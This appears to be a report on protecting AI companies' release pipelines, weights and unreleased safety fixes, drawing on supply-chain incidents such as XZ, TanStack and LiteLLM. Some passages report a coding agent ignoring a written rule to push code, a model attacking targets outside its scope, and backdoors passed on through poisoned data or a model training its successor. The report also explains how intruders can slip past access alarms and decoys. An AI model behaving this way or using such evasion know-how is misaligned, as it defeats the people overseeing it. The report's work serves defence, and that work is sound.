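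A match shows only that the program corresponds to its source. Somebody still has to read the source and decide whether it is safe.

### An update sent to one victim

A rebuilder can check only the releases it knows about. SLSA's draft on threats gives the example of an employee at a code-hosting company who sends altered source code to one customer's build machine and the normal version to everyone else. Someone with a stolen signing key could do the same with a finished update. Outside researchers would be unlikely to find the altered update, because they would all have the normal version.

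A public transparency log makes it harder to hide a special version of an update, even one sent to a single customer. The log lists the hash of every released file. Its operator can add entries, but nobody should be able to remove them. Customers' machines reject any update whose hash isn't in the log, so an attacker has to publish the special version's hash where the developer can see it.

The log hashes its entries in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and so on until a single hash represents the entire list. Changing any old entry would change that final hash. A machine needs only about 20 hashes to check that one file is on a list of a million, because each round of pairing halves the number of hashes. A dishonest operator could still show different lists to different people, so customers or independent observers need to compare the final hashes they receive.

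A log doesn't block a bad update, so somebody has to compare it with the releases the developer meant to publish and notice the extra entry before too much harm has been done. A log could also help a thief if a safeguard depends on secrecy. If an AI company logged the hash of every new safety classifier, someone with a stolen copy could compute its hash and find out whether the company was still using that version.

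### Signing model weights

An AI company can sign a model's weights much as it signs a program, so that its servers can detect if someone has replaced them. A large model usually consists of many files, so the company can hash each one, put the hashes in a list and sign the list. Before loading the model, a server hashes the files again and checks the results against the signed list.

The signature covers only the files on the list. Whoever changed Grok's system prompt in May 2025 didn't need to touch its weights, so checking the weights would not have revealed the change. A useful signature also has to cover the prompt, the classifiers and the software that runs the model. The server should check that the version is current as well, since an older model with a known jailbreak would still have a valid signature.

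Companies often convert weights to a less precise format to make a model cheaper to run. This changes the files and their hashes, so the company has to sign each converted version separately. Preferably, it also provides a provenance record that identifies the original weights and the conversion program. Otherwise an insider could tamper with the model during the conversion and present the result as a routine change.

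### Could somebody repeat the training?

The conversion is a good candidate for a reproducible build because it takes relatively little compute and can be deterministic. Packaging and some kinds of data filtering are good candidates too. Training is much harder to repeat exactly because it uses random numbers to set the starting weights and shuffle the data, and it spreads the arithmetic over many chips that may finish in a different order each time.

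The order of additions matters because computers round numbers. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits. If it adds 4 to 1,000, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first and then adds 1,000, it gets 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. Real chips keep more digits, but training repeats such additions so many times that small differences can grow.

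Wheeler points out that a compiler can do several things at once and still be deterministic, provided its developers make sure that timing doesn't affect the result. An AI company could similarly record the random numbers and fix the order of the additions to make training repeatable, though this may slow it down. The larger problem is that repeating a whole run takes about as much computing power as the original.

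Repeating only parts of the run takes less compute. Suppose the company saves the weights at intervals that divide the run into 100 segments, and an auditor repeats 10 segments chosen at random. If an attacker interfered with one segment, the auditor has a 10% chance of picking it. If the attacker interfered with ten, the chance of picking at least one is about 67%. When repeats differ slightly even without tampering, the auditor also has to decide how much difference to accept, and an attacker's small changes could go undetected within that margin.

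Even an exact rerun of training wouldn't reveal poisoned data. If the original training set contained the 250 poisoned documents from Souly and colleagues' experiment, the rerun would produce the same backdoored model.

Diverse double-compiling has no obvious equivalent for models either. A model that writes training examples for its successor resembles Thompson's compiler, since it could pass on a hidden behaviour. But if an auditor replaced it with a different model, the examples would differ even if neither model was compromised, and so would the successor trained on them. The auditor could compare how the two successors behave, but couldn't expect their weights to match.

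### Who has already read the fix?

All these tools check a release for changes, so they miss an intruder who only reads the fix. In the earlier example of the file checker that ignored the later pages of long documents, suppose an intruder reads the ticket and the engineer's draft but alters nothing. The company then signs the correct package with three separate keys, its provenance record is accurate, an independent rebuild matches, and a public log shows that every customer received the same version. The intruder has still had up to two weeks to use the weakness before the release.

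Uptane, a standard for updating vehicle software, includes attackers reading updates in its list of threats. Encryption can stop outsiders from reading an update in transit, but an intruder in the bug tracker or source control system can read the fix before anyone encrypts it. Even a valid signature on F5's October 2025 patches could not have shown customers that hackers had already read about the flaws.

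## How do AI labs limit what staff and software can read or change?

Signing a finished release doesn't stop someone from reading a fix beforehand, so an AI company also has to control who can open the bug ticket. These controls also make tampering harder, but the best-known standard for them focuses on protecting model weights from theft.

### Fewer readers

The most basic control is least access, which means giving each person and program only the permissions their work requires. It limits what a dishonest employee or a stolen account can reach. LiteLLM's AI agents, for example, only needed to propose changes, but the company gave them a token with the owner's permissions.

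Suppose 200 people can read a company's open security tickets, and each has a 0.5% chance per year of losing control of their account. The chance that an intruder gets at least one of those accounts in a year is 1 − 0.995²⁰⁰, or about 63%. With 20 readers, it is about 10%. The 0.5% is invented, and the calculation assumes accounts are stolen independently, but the number of readers would matter at any plausible rate.

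For *Securing AI Model Weights*, RAND (2024) interviewed 32 experts in security and AI, who disagreed about how many people should have access to a model's weights. Some insisted on a number in the low tens, while others thought that limiting access to so few was unnecessary, impractical or unjustified. Most people who work with weights don't need to copy them, so RAND suggests reducing the conflict by giving them a software interface that runs the model without letting them copy the file.

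An engineer has to read a bug ticket to repair the flaw it describes, but the company can still divide such material so that each team sees only part of it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consider this compartmentalisation the central principle for protecting know-how. For instance, the team that trains a safety classifier could see the classifier's failures but not the rules used to monitor staff, so no single user account would give access to both.

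### Approvals, separate machines and keys

Requiring a second person's approval prevents one employee from quietly changing a filter or exporting the weights. It fails if the two people collude, if the second approves without looking, or if an intruder has both accounts, as happened at LiteLLM in October. It also works poorly for everyday reading, because engineers may open dozens of tickets a day, while exports of weights are rare enough for a colleague to check each one.

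Isolation keeps a compromised tool from reaching data and systems it doesn't need. LiteLLM's security scanner could read the passwords for publishing releases because both were in the same environment. Attackers can also get in through employees' own computers. RAND cites the breach of the password manager LastPass, which began when attackers exploited a flaw in media software on an employee's personal computer, more than two years after a patch came out. At its third security level, RAND recommends separate devices for work with model weights.

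Keeping keys in special hardware stops an intruder from copying them, but the intruder can still misuse them while inside, as happened at Red Hat. Confidential computing, a related technique, keeps data encrypted in a computer's memory and decrypts it only inside a protected part of the processor, so an administrator of the machine can't simply copy the weights while the model is running. RAND's experts overwhelmingly supported confidential computing as the next step for protecting weights, although it wasn't ready for production use in mid-2024.

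Software agents need the same technical limits as people because they can ignore written instructions. techtrenches.dev's *Same Song, New Ticker* describes a coding agent that ignored a rule written in capital letters and twice sent code to a shared repository. The agent could not have done this if its account had lacked permission. This is one programmer's anecdote, but it fits AISI's finding that GPT-6 Astra occasionally attacked targets outside its scope despite explicit instructions. RAND likewise advises companies to enforce security policies through code instead of relying on people to comply.

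### Logs and vetting

An access log may be the only evidence that somebody read a fix. An intruder with administrator access could erase it, so a careful company sends the entries to a separate system that the pipeline's administrators can't edit. Banerjee and Aarne list such tamper-proof logs among the main defences against altered models, along with access controls and insider-threat programmes. But a log is little use if nobody checks it. Google's logs held evidence of Linwei Ding's uploads for over a year before anyone searched them.

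Staff vetting is meant to catch people who take a job in order to steal. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that the company warned investors about applicants with false identities and employees under outside pressure. A background check may expose a false identity, but it can't predict whether an honest recruit will start a rival company years later or give in to blackmail.

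### RAND's five security levels

RAND grouped these controls into five levels, each designed for a stronger class of attacker than the last. It listed 38 ways to steal weights and, with the experts' help, scored how feasible each method would be for each class of attacker, from 1 (low) to 5 (high). A defence against a method generally belongs to the lowest level where that method scored above 1. RAND also required more independent layers of security at the higher levels, in case some fail.

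| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Examples of what it adds | Independent layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Least access, access logs | Not specified |
| 2 | Professionals making opportunistic or moderate efforts | Weights kept only on servers, outside security reviews | Not specified |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Restricted interfaces, approval by several people, an insider-threat programme | 2 |
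| 4 | Most standard operations by leading state-backed groups | Hardware limits on output, hardware-protected logs, occasional tests of employees' integrity | 4 |
| 5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Storage on a completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone | 8 |

RAND's security levels first address insiders at level 3, and RAND warns that insiders are among the biggest risks to a company that stops at level 2. But level 3 was designed for threats such as disgruntled employees. RAND also lists bribery, extortion and placing a candidate in a job as attack methods, and an intelligence service can use these with far more money and patience than a lone employee. A company at level 3 may therefore still be unprepared for an engineer who works for a foreign government.

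RAND wrote in 2024 that level 5 was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from the national security community. The experts mostly agreed on levels 1 and 2 but disagreed more about the higher ones. Some thought level 3 would be enough against every attacker, while others believed no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. The levels therefore summarise expert judgement, and nobody has measured how often companies at each level suffer theft.

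RAND's report covers only the theft of weights and leaves out tampering, source code and training data. Some of its controls also help against tampering. At RAND's level 3, a company regularly compares its systems with a known good configuration, and at level 4, all the software it uses has to meet SLSA's Level 3. But an insider can poison training data without stealing weights, so a high RAND level isn't evidence that a company could stop the poisoning.

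Banerjee and Aarne found no comparable set of levels for tampering. They want the US standards agency NIST to write voluntary ones. They also propose exercises in which intelligence agencies test the AI companies' infrastructure, while private security firms try to poison those companies' models.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues have added a parallel scale for written know-how. A company can choose different levels for different assets, such as level 4 for weights and level 2 for know-how. Level 2 may be reasonable for training methods, but it might not protect notes on unfixed jailbreaks from the company's own staff, even while level 4 protects the weights against governments.

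### Why egress limits do little for written fixes

An egress limit, which caps how fast data can leave a network, slows the theft of model weights because the weights are large. RAND puts the biggest models in the terabytes. If a company caps outgoing data at 1 megabyte a second, a thief needs about 11.6 days to copy out one terabyte. The same cap barely slows the theft of small files. A 50-kilobyte file describing a safety filter takes a twentieth of a second to copy out, and 20,000 such files take less than 17 minutes.

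A stricter cap wouldn't solve the problem. To delay the 50-kilobyte file by a day, the company would have to limit traffic to about 0.6 bytes a second, which is slower than most people type.

For weights, the cap gives the company time to notice the theft, but perhaps not enough. Mandiant's median time to discover espionage is 122 days, and the company would have to lower the cap to about 95 kilobytes a second for a terabyte to take that long to send. A thief could also convert the weights to a less precise format first, and halving the file's size would halve the time.

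RAND's experts argued heatedly about these limits. Some considered them extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought they were ineffective and would severely harm legitimate use. Either view could be right, depending on the system. A cap of one megabyte a second allows roughly 170,000 English words each second, so a server that only sends text to customers might never reach it. Researchers who move whole models between data centres would reach it immediately, and every exception made for them gives a thief another possible way to get data out. At level 4, RAND wants hardware to enforce the limit so that someone who takes over the software can't remove it.

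Text can also leak without crossing the network, because people can repeat it in conversation, see it on someone else's screen or remember it. To protect a one-page description of a filter's weakness, the company mostly has to rely on limiting how many people can read it and recording what they open.

### What Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind say

Of the three companies, Anthropic has recently given the most detail about its internal security. On 30 November 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said it had set up highly restricted computing clusters for training and running its most sensitive models. According to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, the company plans to move more of its research into similar environments to protect its algorithmic secrets. This plan matters more for preventing leaks of safety fixes than the existing clusters do, because it could cover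 the code and notes that researchers use every day.

Amodei also said that Anthropic had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems, a scale he described as typical of what AI-driven searches are finding across the industry. Without knowing how serious the issues were or how many remain, an outsider can't tell how secure the systems are now.

Anthropic is also replacing outside software with its own, partly written by Claude. RAND recommends something similar only at level 5. The change would reduce Anthropic's exposure to attacks like those on Axios and TanStack, but it also makes the company depend more on Claude. If someone had planted a backdoor in the model, Claude could put the same weakness into many of the replacements.

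It is less clear how well Anthropic's controls would work against a skilled insider. When the company tightened its protections in May 2025, it explicitly excluded sophisticated insiders from their scope. It has since rewritten its safety policy, and Delaney and colleagues note that version 3.0, from February 2026, has a threshold for AI systems that get opportunities for high-stakes sabotage, which brings tampering by models into the policy.

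In August Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk that its models would tamper with an organisation's systems or decisions from "very low" to "low". SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026) reports that the company cited recent cybersecurity incidents involving its models. Although this is Anthropic's own judgement, it is more believable than a reassurance would be, because the company gains little by making its models look riskier.

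OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as Delaney and colleagues quote it, calls for safeguards that withstand malicious people inside or outside the company as well as misaligned models. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework gives examples of precautions for internal uses where a model might undermine human control. Neither statement shows how many employees can read an unreleased filter.

| Company | What it has promised or planned | What it says it has done | What outside evidence there is |
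|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Move more research into restricted clusters | Set up the first clusters, fixed 18,000 issues, delayed a training run | Outside evaluators have started work |
| OpenAI | Safeguards that withstand insiders and misaligned models | Began phasing in stricter rules for outside packages after the Axios attack | The TanStack attack infected two devices that didn't have the new settings |
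| Google and Google DeepMind | Precautions for models that might undermine human control | Monitored and logged certain data transfers | Prosecutors showed that an engineer's uploads went unnoticed for months |

The outside evidence about OpenAI and Google comes from failures, partly because a theft may lead to a trial or a public notice, while an access rule that keeps somebody out usually leads to neither. The table therefore can't show which company has the best security.

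### Has anyone outside checked?

Anthropic has promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's. Its chief executive says in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that this work has begun. OpenAI has made the same commitment. If the evaluators could look at permission lists and logs, they could check claims that outsiders currently have to take on trust.

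The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, welcomes the arrangement but argues that the companies aren't giving evaluators the full access they promised, because they have intellectual property to protect. Limiting access also has a security benefit, since an intruder who stole an evaluator's account could read everything that evaluator can. But evaluators can't confirm that the access controls work without seeing them.

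*Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, a post on the blog thezvi, reports that METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, questioned the method behind an Anthropic risk report but agreed that the risk was low. This supports the company's conclusion, but reviewing a risk estimate is different from inspecting who can open which files.

Even a simple public claim can be hard to check. Anthropic says it delayed a training run, but a techtrenches.dev writer points out that nobody outside the company saw the original start date or will see the actual one. He still believes the company delayed something, because it had already mentioned a delay in its October filing to investors, where a false statement carries legal risk. That risk makes the claim more credible than if it appeared only in a blog post, though the company still chooses which facts to disclose.

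### What secrecy and approvals cost

Anthropic told investors that it had put off training a new model for more than a month to strengthen its protection against the theft of weights, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026). By the end of November the delay was at least six weeks, and Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reports that Amodei may extend it if he isn't satisfied by January. Some of that time is for work on alignment rather than security.

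Amodei considers six weeks substantial because the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. For a company three months ahead of its closest rival, six weeks is about half its lead. Anthropic is also moving more than 100 employees to safety and security work, after moving dozens from its training and other technical teams. A company with less money or a smaller lead might decide that it can't do the same, especially if its rivals don't.

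Security measures quickly become more burdensome at the higher levels. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe protecting know-how with shielded rooms, vetting to government standards and limits on researchers' travel and communication. They expect these measures to disrupt daily work more than the equivalent protection for weights, because weights can stay in one place while ideas are spread across people and documents.

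These restrictions would also hurt safety research. A researcher who can't read about another team's failed filter may repeat the mistake, and an outside expert who can't see the filter can't point out what it misses. In the earlier example, an outside tester who could use the product found that the file checker ignored the later pages of long documents. The tester could still have reported this flaw if the checker's design had been secret, but not if outside testing had been banned.

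Approvals can also delay the fixes they protect. If a second review adds two days to a fix that would otherwise take 14, an attacker who already knows about the weakness has 16 days to use it. In the same week as the October attack, LiteLLM relaxed its approval rule to avoid such delays. A company can avoid some of the delay without dropping the review by paying reviewers to be on call for urgent fixes.

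### What the law requires

California's SB 53 requires large AI developers to publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must describe how the company protects the weights of unreleased models from unauthorised modification or transfer by people inside or outside the company. This requirement covers only weights, so a company could meet it without explaining who can read its safety fixes or related records, such as bug tickets and lists of examples that a filter misses.

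Developers must also describe how they manage catastrophic risks from using their own models internally, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. They must report on those risks every three months or on another reasonable schedule. Delaney and colleagues say New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has substantially the same text. They point out that neither law sets a minimum standard for the plan. A company with weak internal controls can comply by describing them accurately and keeping to them.

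The practical effect of these duties depends on what the companies write. Anthropic wrote a compliance framework for SB 53 that is separate from its own safety policy. In a list of criticisms that thezvi reproduces, Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, objects that this framework is weaker and has no binding provisions on internal use.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires companies that sign it to protect against insider threats, including theft or sabotage by their own models. They must also describe to the EU's AI Office all their security measures and how they use a model to develop, oversee or evaluate other models. Developers that don't sign the code must show in some other way that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Delaney and colleagues think the Act arguably covers internal use of models, but its text doesn't settle the question.

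The Californian law might not require developers to tell a regulator about a leak of safety fixes. It gives them 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if people could soon be killed or seriously hurt. But unauthorised access to a model's weights counts as such an incident only if it results in death or injury, and an intruder could read draft filters without accessing the weights.

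## How is a compromised channel found and closed?

A company has to notice a leak before it can report or repair it. In the six compromises below, detection took from minutes to more than three years. The table gives two delays because an intruder may have access long before altering a release.

| Case | What drew attention | Who noticed | Time since earliest known access | Time since first altered release |
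|---|---|---|---|---|
| Juniper | An internal code review | The developer | At least 3 years 4 months | 3 years 4 months |
| SolarWinds | FireEye's discovery that it had been hacked | A customer | About 23 months | About 9 months |
| XZ Utils | Slow logins and memory errors | A user outside the project | 15 months after Jia Tan could add code directly | 34 days |
| F5 | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Roughly 20 months | No known altered release |
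| LiteLLM, March 2026 | A crashed computer | A user | Up to 5 days | Under 40 minutes |
| TanStack | Suspicious new packages | Outside researchers | Nearly 9 hours | 20 to 30 minutes |

F5 told investors only that it "learned" of the hackers on 9 August 2025. The estimate of when they broke in comes from unnamed people quoted in Insurance Journal (2025).

Outsiders noticed at least four of the six compromises, and Juniper is the only developer known to have found its own. TanStack learned of its compromise from several outsiders at almost the same time. Kurmi (2026) writes that the security firm StepSecurity detected the compromised packages with an automated analysis tool and told the maintainers. TanStack's *Postmortem* credits Kurmi in its summary but a researcher called carlini in its timeline.

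Attackers' mistakes helped reveal the compromise in three cases. Freund looked into XZ because a failed login took 0.8 seconds instead of 0.3. The LiteLLM malware crashed a FutureSearch engineer's computer. TanStack considers itself lucky that the malware broke the project's tests and reused a published script, which made it easier to recognise.

These six cases can't show how long a typical compromise lasts, because they don't include undiscovered ones. They may also make developers look worse at detection than they are, since a company that catches an intruder early may never announce it. The two fastest discoveries involved packages on public registries, where researchers look for malware. An intruder who only reads a bug tracker leaves no package for those researchers to examine.

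Grafana Labs, which makes software for monitoring computer systems, learned of such a theft through a ransom demand. According to its *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* (2026), someone began copying its private code on 14 May 2026, and the company became aware of this 43 hours later. Someone who wanted to keep reading the company's fixes would have had no reason to send a ransom demand.

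### Looking for altered releases

A developer can have a separate team rebuild each release and compare the results. Even without an exact rebuild, it can compare a package with the source code. *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain* treats a mismatch as a warning sign. FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) notes that the malicious LiteLLM version had no matching release on GitHub, so an automatic comparison could have flagged it as soon as it appeared.

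This method misses changes to the source code itself, as at Juniper, and it also depends on which files the rebuilder starts from. Someone who rebuilt Debian's XZ package from the altered release files would have reproduced the backdoor. Freund found that the hidden script ran only when someone was building a Debian or Red Hat-style package, so a researcher who compiled the same files by hand would have got a clean program. This restriction was probably meant to frustrate investigators.

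An alert for packages published by a failed build run would have been very fast at TanStack, where the first failed run ended eight seconds after the first malicious packages appeared. The second batch followed about five and a half minutes later. That was probably too soon for a person to respond, but an automatic block on publishing might have stopped it. The alert would miss malware that passes the tests, and it would have missed the March attack on LiteLLM, where the attackers uploaded their versions directly. To catch a direct upload, a developer needs an alert for every publication and a list of the releases its staff intended to make.

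### Looking for someone who only reads

To catch someone misusing read access, a company can record what each account normally opens and downloads, and investigate large deviations. This works best against someone who reads a lot quickly. Mozilla's intruder opened 185 restricted bug reports. If spread evenly over the 11 months from September 2014, that would be about four a week, which might look like an engineer's normal work.

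A more sensitive alarm would catch more slow readers but also produce more false alarms. In a company with 500 accounts, a false alarm for one account in a thousand each day would mean one every two days on average, and staff may soon stop taking the alarms seriously. An insider whose job includes reading every security ticket may never depart from the baseline.

Baselines for outgoing traffic have similar gaps. The TanStack malware sent stolen credentials through an encrypted public messaging network, so defenders had no attacker-owned server to look for. The LiteLLM malware used a web address that resembled the company's own. At Grafana Labs, the thief probably didn't need to send anything through the company's network because the code was on GitHub.

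Decoys are files or credentials that no honest employee has a reason to use. A fake password for a release server works well because malware that collects every password it finds will take the fake one too. Any attempt to use it then raises an alarm. Decoy bug reports are harder to manage because engineers, search tools and AI agents may open them during normal work.

Suppose a tracker has 200 open tickets, ten of them decoys. An intruder who opens 20 at random has about a 66% chance of opening at least one decoy. The chance drops to 5% if the intruder opens only one random ticket, and an insider who knows which tickets are fake can avoid them.

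A company can also identify the source of a leak by giving each reader a slightly different copy of a document. Using two possible wordings in each of eight places creates enough distinct copies for 256 readers (2⁸). But a thief can paraphrase the text, and two readers who compare copies can find the differences. A match identifies an account, which an intruder may have stolen from an innocent employee.

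The company also has to see the leaked copy, but someone can exploit a flaw without publishing the report that described it. Marks in technical examples may survive better than marks in prose. Luigi Auriemma recognised data from his report in the code that leaked from Microsoft's programme in 2012. If Microsoft had given each security firm an example with different harmless data, it might have been able to tell immediately from the leaked code which firm was the source.

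### Before anyone changes a password

Once a company suspects an intruder, a small team should plan the response on systems the intruder can't read, using new accounts and clean computers instead of the company's usual chat or bug tracker. The team also has to keep its messages away from any AI agent that might be involved or whose logs others could read.

Freund did something similar when he reported the backdoor to the Linux distributions instead of the XZ project, because one of the project's maintainers seemed to be involved. His caution was justified, since Jia Tan was still receiving the project's private bug reports. In the LiteLLM attack, FutureSearch saw the project owner's account close the public warning as "not planned" while hundreds of automated accounts flooded the discussion. It concluded that the attackers had very likely taken over the owner's account.

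Next, the team should copy logs, disks and, if possible, the contents of computers' memory to storage the intruder can't reach. TanStack deleted every cache entry for its repositories about two hours after the attack. This removed the planted files, but TanStack's postmortem still lists as an open question whether the attacker had also planted files in a second set of caches. Copies made before the deletion might have answered that question.

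The order can also matter because revoking a stolen token can cause malware to delete files. *Mini Shai-Hulud May 11 Wave (CVE-2026-45321)* (NewMaxx, 2026) describes this behavior in the TanStack attack. A team that revoked the token before copying an infected computer's disk could lose both the evidence and the employee's work.

Preserving evidence shouldn't delay the withdrawal of a malicious release, because more customers may install it every minute. The developer may need help withdrawing it. TanStack couldn't withdraw most of its packages itself, because npm doesn't let developers remove packages that other software depends on. It had to wait for npm's staff, which left the malicious versions available for hours longer.

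### Removing access everywhere at once

If a company closes stolen accounts one at a time, the intruder can create new ones in between. It's safer to find every route in first and then close them together, although the intruder can keep reading during the search.

Grafana Labs missed one credential when it replaced those it believed the TanStack malware had stolen from its build machines on the evening of 11 May. Sixty hours after the theft, someone used that credential to make a malicious change, and later copied all of the company's repositories. CloudSEK, a security firm quoted by Business Standard, warns that stolen credentials can stay useful for weeks or months after a bad package disappears.

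After confirming the second intrusion, Grafana Labs suspended every application connected to its GitHub account, including those it had no reason to suspect. The company still took about 30 hours to replace or suspend the last credential the intruder might have reached.

Replacing every credential is safer than trying to find the stolen ones. If a company has to find 200 stolen credentials and has a 99% chance of finding each, its chance of finding them all is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%. This assumes that each miss is independent, but people might overlook a whole group of credentials at once because nobody remembers the system that uses them.

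### Why OpenAI waited a month to revoke its certificate

A company also has to replace any signing keys the intruder might have copied, but doing so can stop genuine software from working. After the TanStack attack, OpenAI announced on 13 May 2026 that it would revoke the old certificate for its Mac apps on 12 June, which gave users 30 days to install versions signed with the new one. Revoking the old certificate immediately could have made Macs block new downloads and first launches of genuine apps signed with it.

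OpenAI could wait to revoke the old certificate because it had already arranged to block new notarizations with it. Macs would therefore block a fake app unless the user deliberately bypassed the warning. OpenAI also checked past notarizations and found no software it hadn't meant to sign. It promised to revoke the certificate sooner if it found any misuse.

That seems a reasonable trade-off, although people who ignore warnings were at some risk for a month. It worked because Apple provides a second check. A company whose servers accept any model weights signed with its own key has no such check, so it should normally stop trusting a stolen key immediately.

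In October 2025, about two months after it learned of the hackers, F5 replaced the keys that sign BIG-IP software. The Stack quotes Ryan Dewhurst of the security firm watchTowr, who said that F5 had not ruled out theft of the old keys. F5's *New Features in BIG-IP Version 17.1.3* warns that older BIG-IP versions might not automatically verify software signed with the new keys.

The machines of customers who most needed the October patches might therefore not recognise the signature. F5's *Updates to BIG-IP Image Signing and Verification Process* (2025) points them to instructions for checking the software themselves. A customer who skipped that check could have installed a malicious update. A developer can avoid this by installing its next public key on customers' machines while the current key is still safe.

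### Rebuilding and checking past releases

The next step is to rebuild the pipeline on clean machines, using tools and source code from before the intrusion or from somewhere the intruder couldn't reach. If the intruder arrived in late 2023, a backup from 2024 may contain their changes. An AI company's last model from before the intrusion may be too old to sell, and the company needs to check every later model for tampering.

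The rebuilt pipeline should also close the route the attacker used. InfoQ (2026) reports that TanStack removed the unsafe workflow pattern and pinned the outside components in its pipeline to exact versions. Dholakia and Jaff describe how LiteLLM separated its tests, security scans and publishing so that a compromised scanner couldn't read the release passwords again.

LiteLLM paused new releases and compared 20 earlier PyPI packages and 20 Docker images with the matching source code. It reported that all of them matched and none contained the known signs of the attack, and it published the hash of each so that customers could check their own copies. The comparison was a good test for malicious packages uploaded without a change to the source. It could not have found malicious code already in the source, but LiteLLM checked the source separately.

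Grafana Labs first had to undo changes that an intruder had made through stolen application accounts. It then scanned 1,200 repositories and carried out 2,300 reviews of changes to one especially important repository. Few companies could examine their training data this thoroughly, because a training set may contain billions of documents and a poisoned document may look harmless.

### Which exposed fixes to ship early

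The company should assume that the intruder read every draft fix the stolen accounts could open, unless complete logs show otherwise. The next step depends on whether each fix still works once the intruder knows about it.

| What the intruder could read | Best response | When |
|---|---|---|
| A draft security patch | Finish and release it early | Without waiting for the intruder's removal |
| An unrepaired jailbreak | Add a temporary filter and watch for attempts | Without waiting |
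| A classifier's training examples | Collect new examples and retrain | Prepare separately, release after removal |
| Held-out tests | Write new ones | Prepare separately, use after removal |
| Monitoring rules | Keep the old rules and add secret ones | Immediately, on separate systems |
| A training method | Usually nothing | No deadline |

If an intruder has already read a draft security patch, the company needn't delay releasing it, because the intruder will learn nothing new about the flaw from the release. Suppose a company plans to release a patch on day 14, and customers will install it a week after release. On day 4, the company discovers that an intruder has been reading the draft since day 0. If it can release the patch on day 7, the intruder has 14 days to use the flaw instead of 21. Other attackers, who learn of the flaw from the release, have seven days either way.

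This works only if the rushed patch fixes the flaw. Attackers found ways around Microsoft's first SharePoint patches in 2025, and a bad patch can reveal a flaw without fixing it. An emergency release may also warn the intruder that someone has noticed them. Waiting to release the patch could make sense if the company expects to remove the intruder within a day or two, but not if the search might take months.

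F5 may have needed its 67 days to write and test the patches. A company in that position can still tell customers how to reduce the danger, for instance by switching off the affected feature, but other attackers can also learn from the warning where to look. A company that runs its AI model centrally has an easier choice because it can switch the feature off itself without explaining why.

Retraining a classifier is wasted work if the intruder can still read the systems the company uses to retrain it. The new classifier should also differ substantially from the old one, because adding only a few examples to the leaked set would leave the intruder with a good idea of what the classifier still misses.

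Monitoring rules can still be useful after they leak. If an alarm goes off when someone opens 50 restricted tickets in a day, an intruder who knows this may stop at 45. A new rule could flag accounts that repeatedly stop just below the old limit. For this to work, the company has to keep the old alarm running so that the intruder still tries to avoid it.

### When is it safe to start again?

A developer may never be certain that an intruder has gone. F5 said in its filing that it believed it had contained the hackers and that it had seen no new unauthorised activity since. But the hackers had reportedly been inactive for over a year at an earlier point. They could also have created an account that investigators mistook for a legitimate one, or recruited an employee who still works there.

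A month of monitoring that finds nothing is weak evidence that an intruder has lost access if that intruder can wait before acting. As an invented example, suppose there is a 20% chance that the intruder still has a way in after the clean-up. If a month of monitoring would catch an active intruder 70% of the time, finding nothing lowers that chance to about 7%. If the intruder is deliberately waiting and monitoring would catch them only 10% of the time, finding nothing lowers it only to about 18%.

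If a company stopped all updates until it was certain that the channel was secure, customers would be left with every weakness it had found since the last update. Grafana Labs froze only non-critical changes. After eight days, it began lifting the freeze for each repository once staff had fully reviewed it and switched it to short-lived credentials with narrow permissions. A credential that expires within minutes or hours limits the damage if the company has missed a theft.

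Grafana Labs also hired Mandiant, which could search the company's logs directly. Mandiant found no evidence of tampering in the company's public code or the production code it delivers to users. Mandiant finished on 18 June, more than three weeks after the company began lifting the freeze, so its findings could support that decision only in hindsight.

For an ordinary update, good evidence that the channel is closed would include an explanation of how the intruder got in that fits the surviving logs, and proof that the same route no longer works. The company should have replaced every credential the intruder could reach, and a team with separate machines should be able to reproduce the new release. The company should also test its alarms by having someone imitate the intruder. An urgent security patch can justify a lower standard, especially if a few people can build and check it outside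 the old pipeline.

Nearly all of this evidence concerns whether somebody can still alter a release. No test comparable to a matching rebuild can show that nobody is still reading the bug tracker. A company may therefore have good reason to resume its updates while keeping descriptions of unfixed flaws on a separate system with very few readers.
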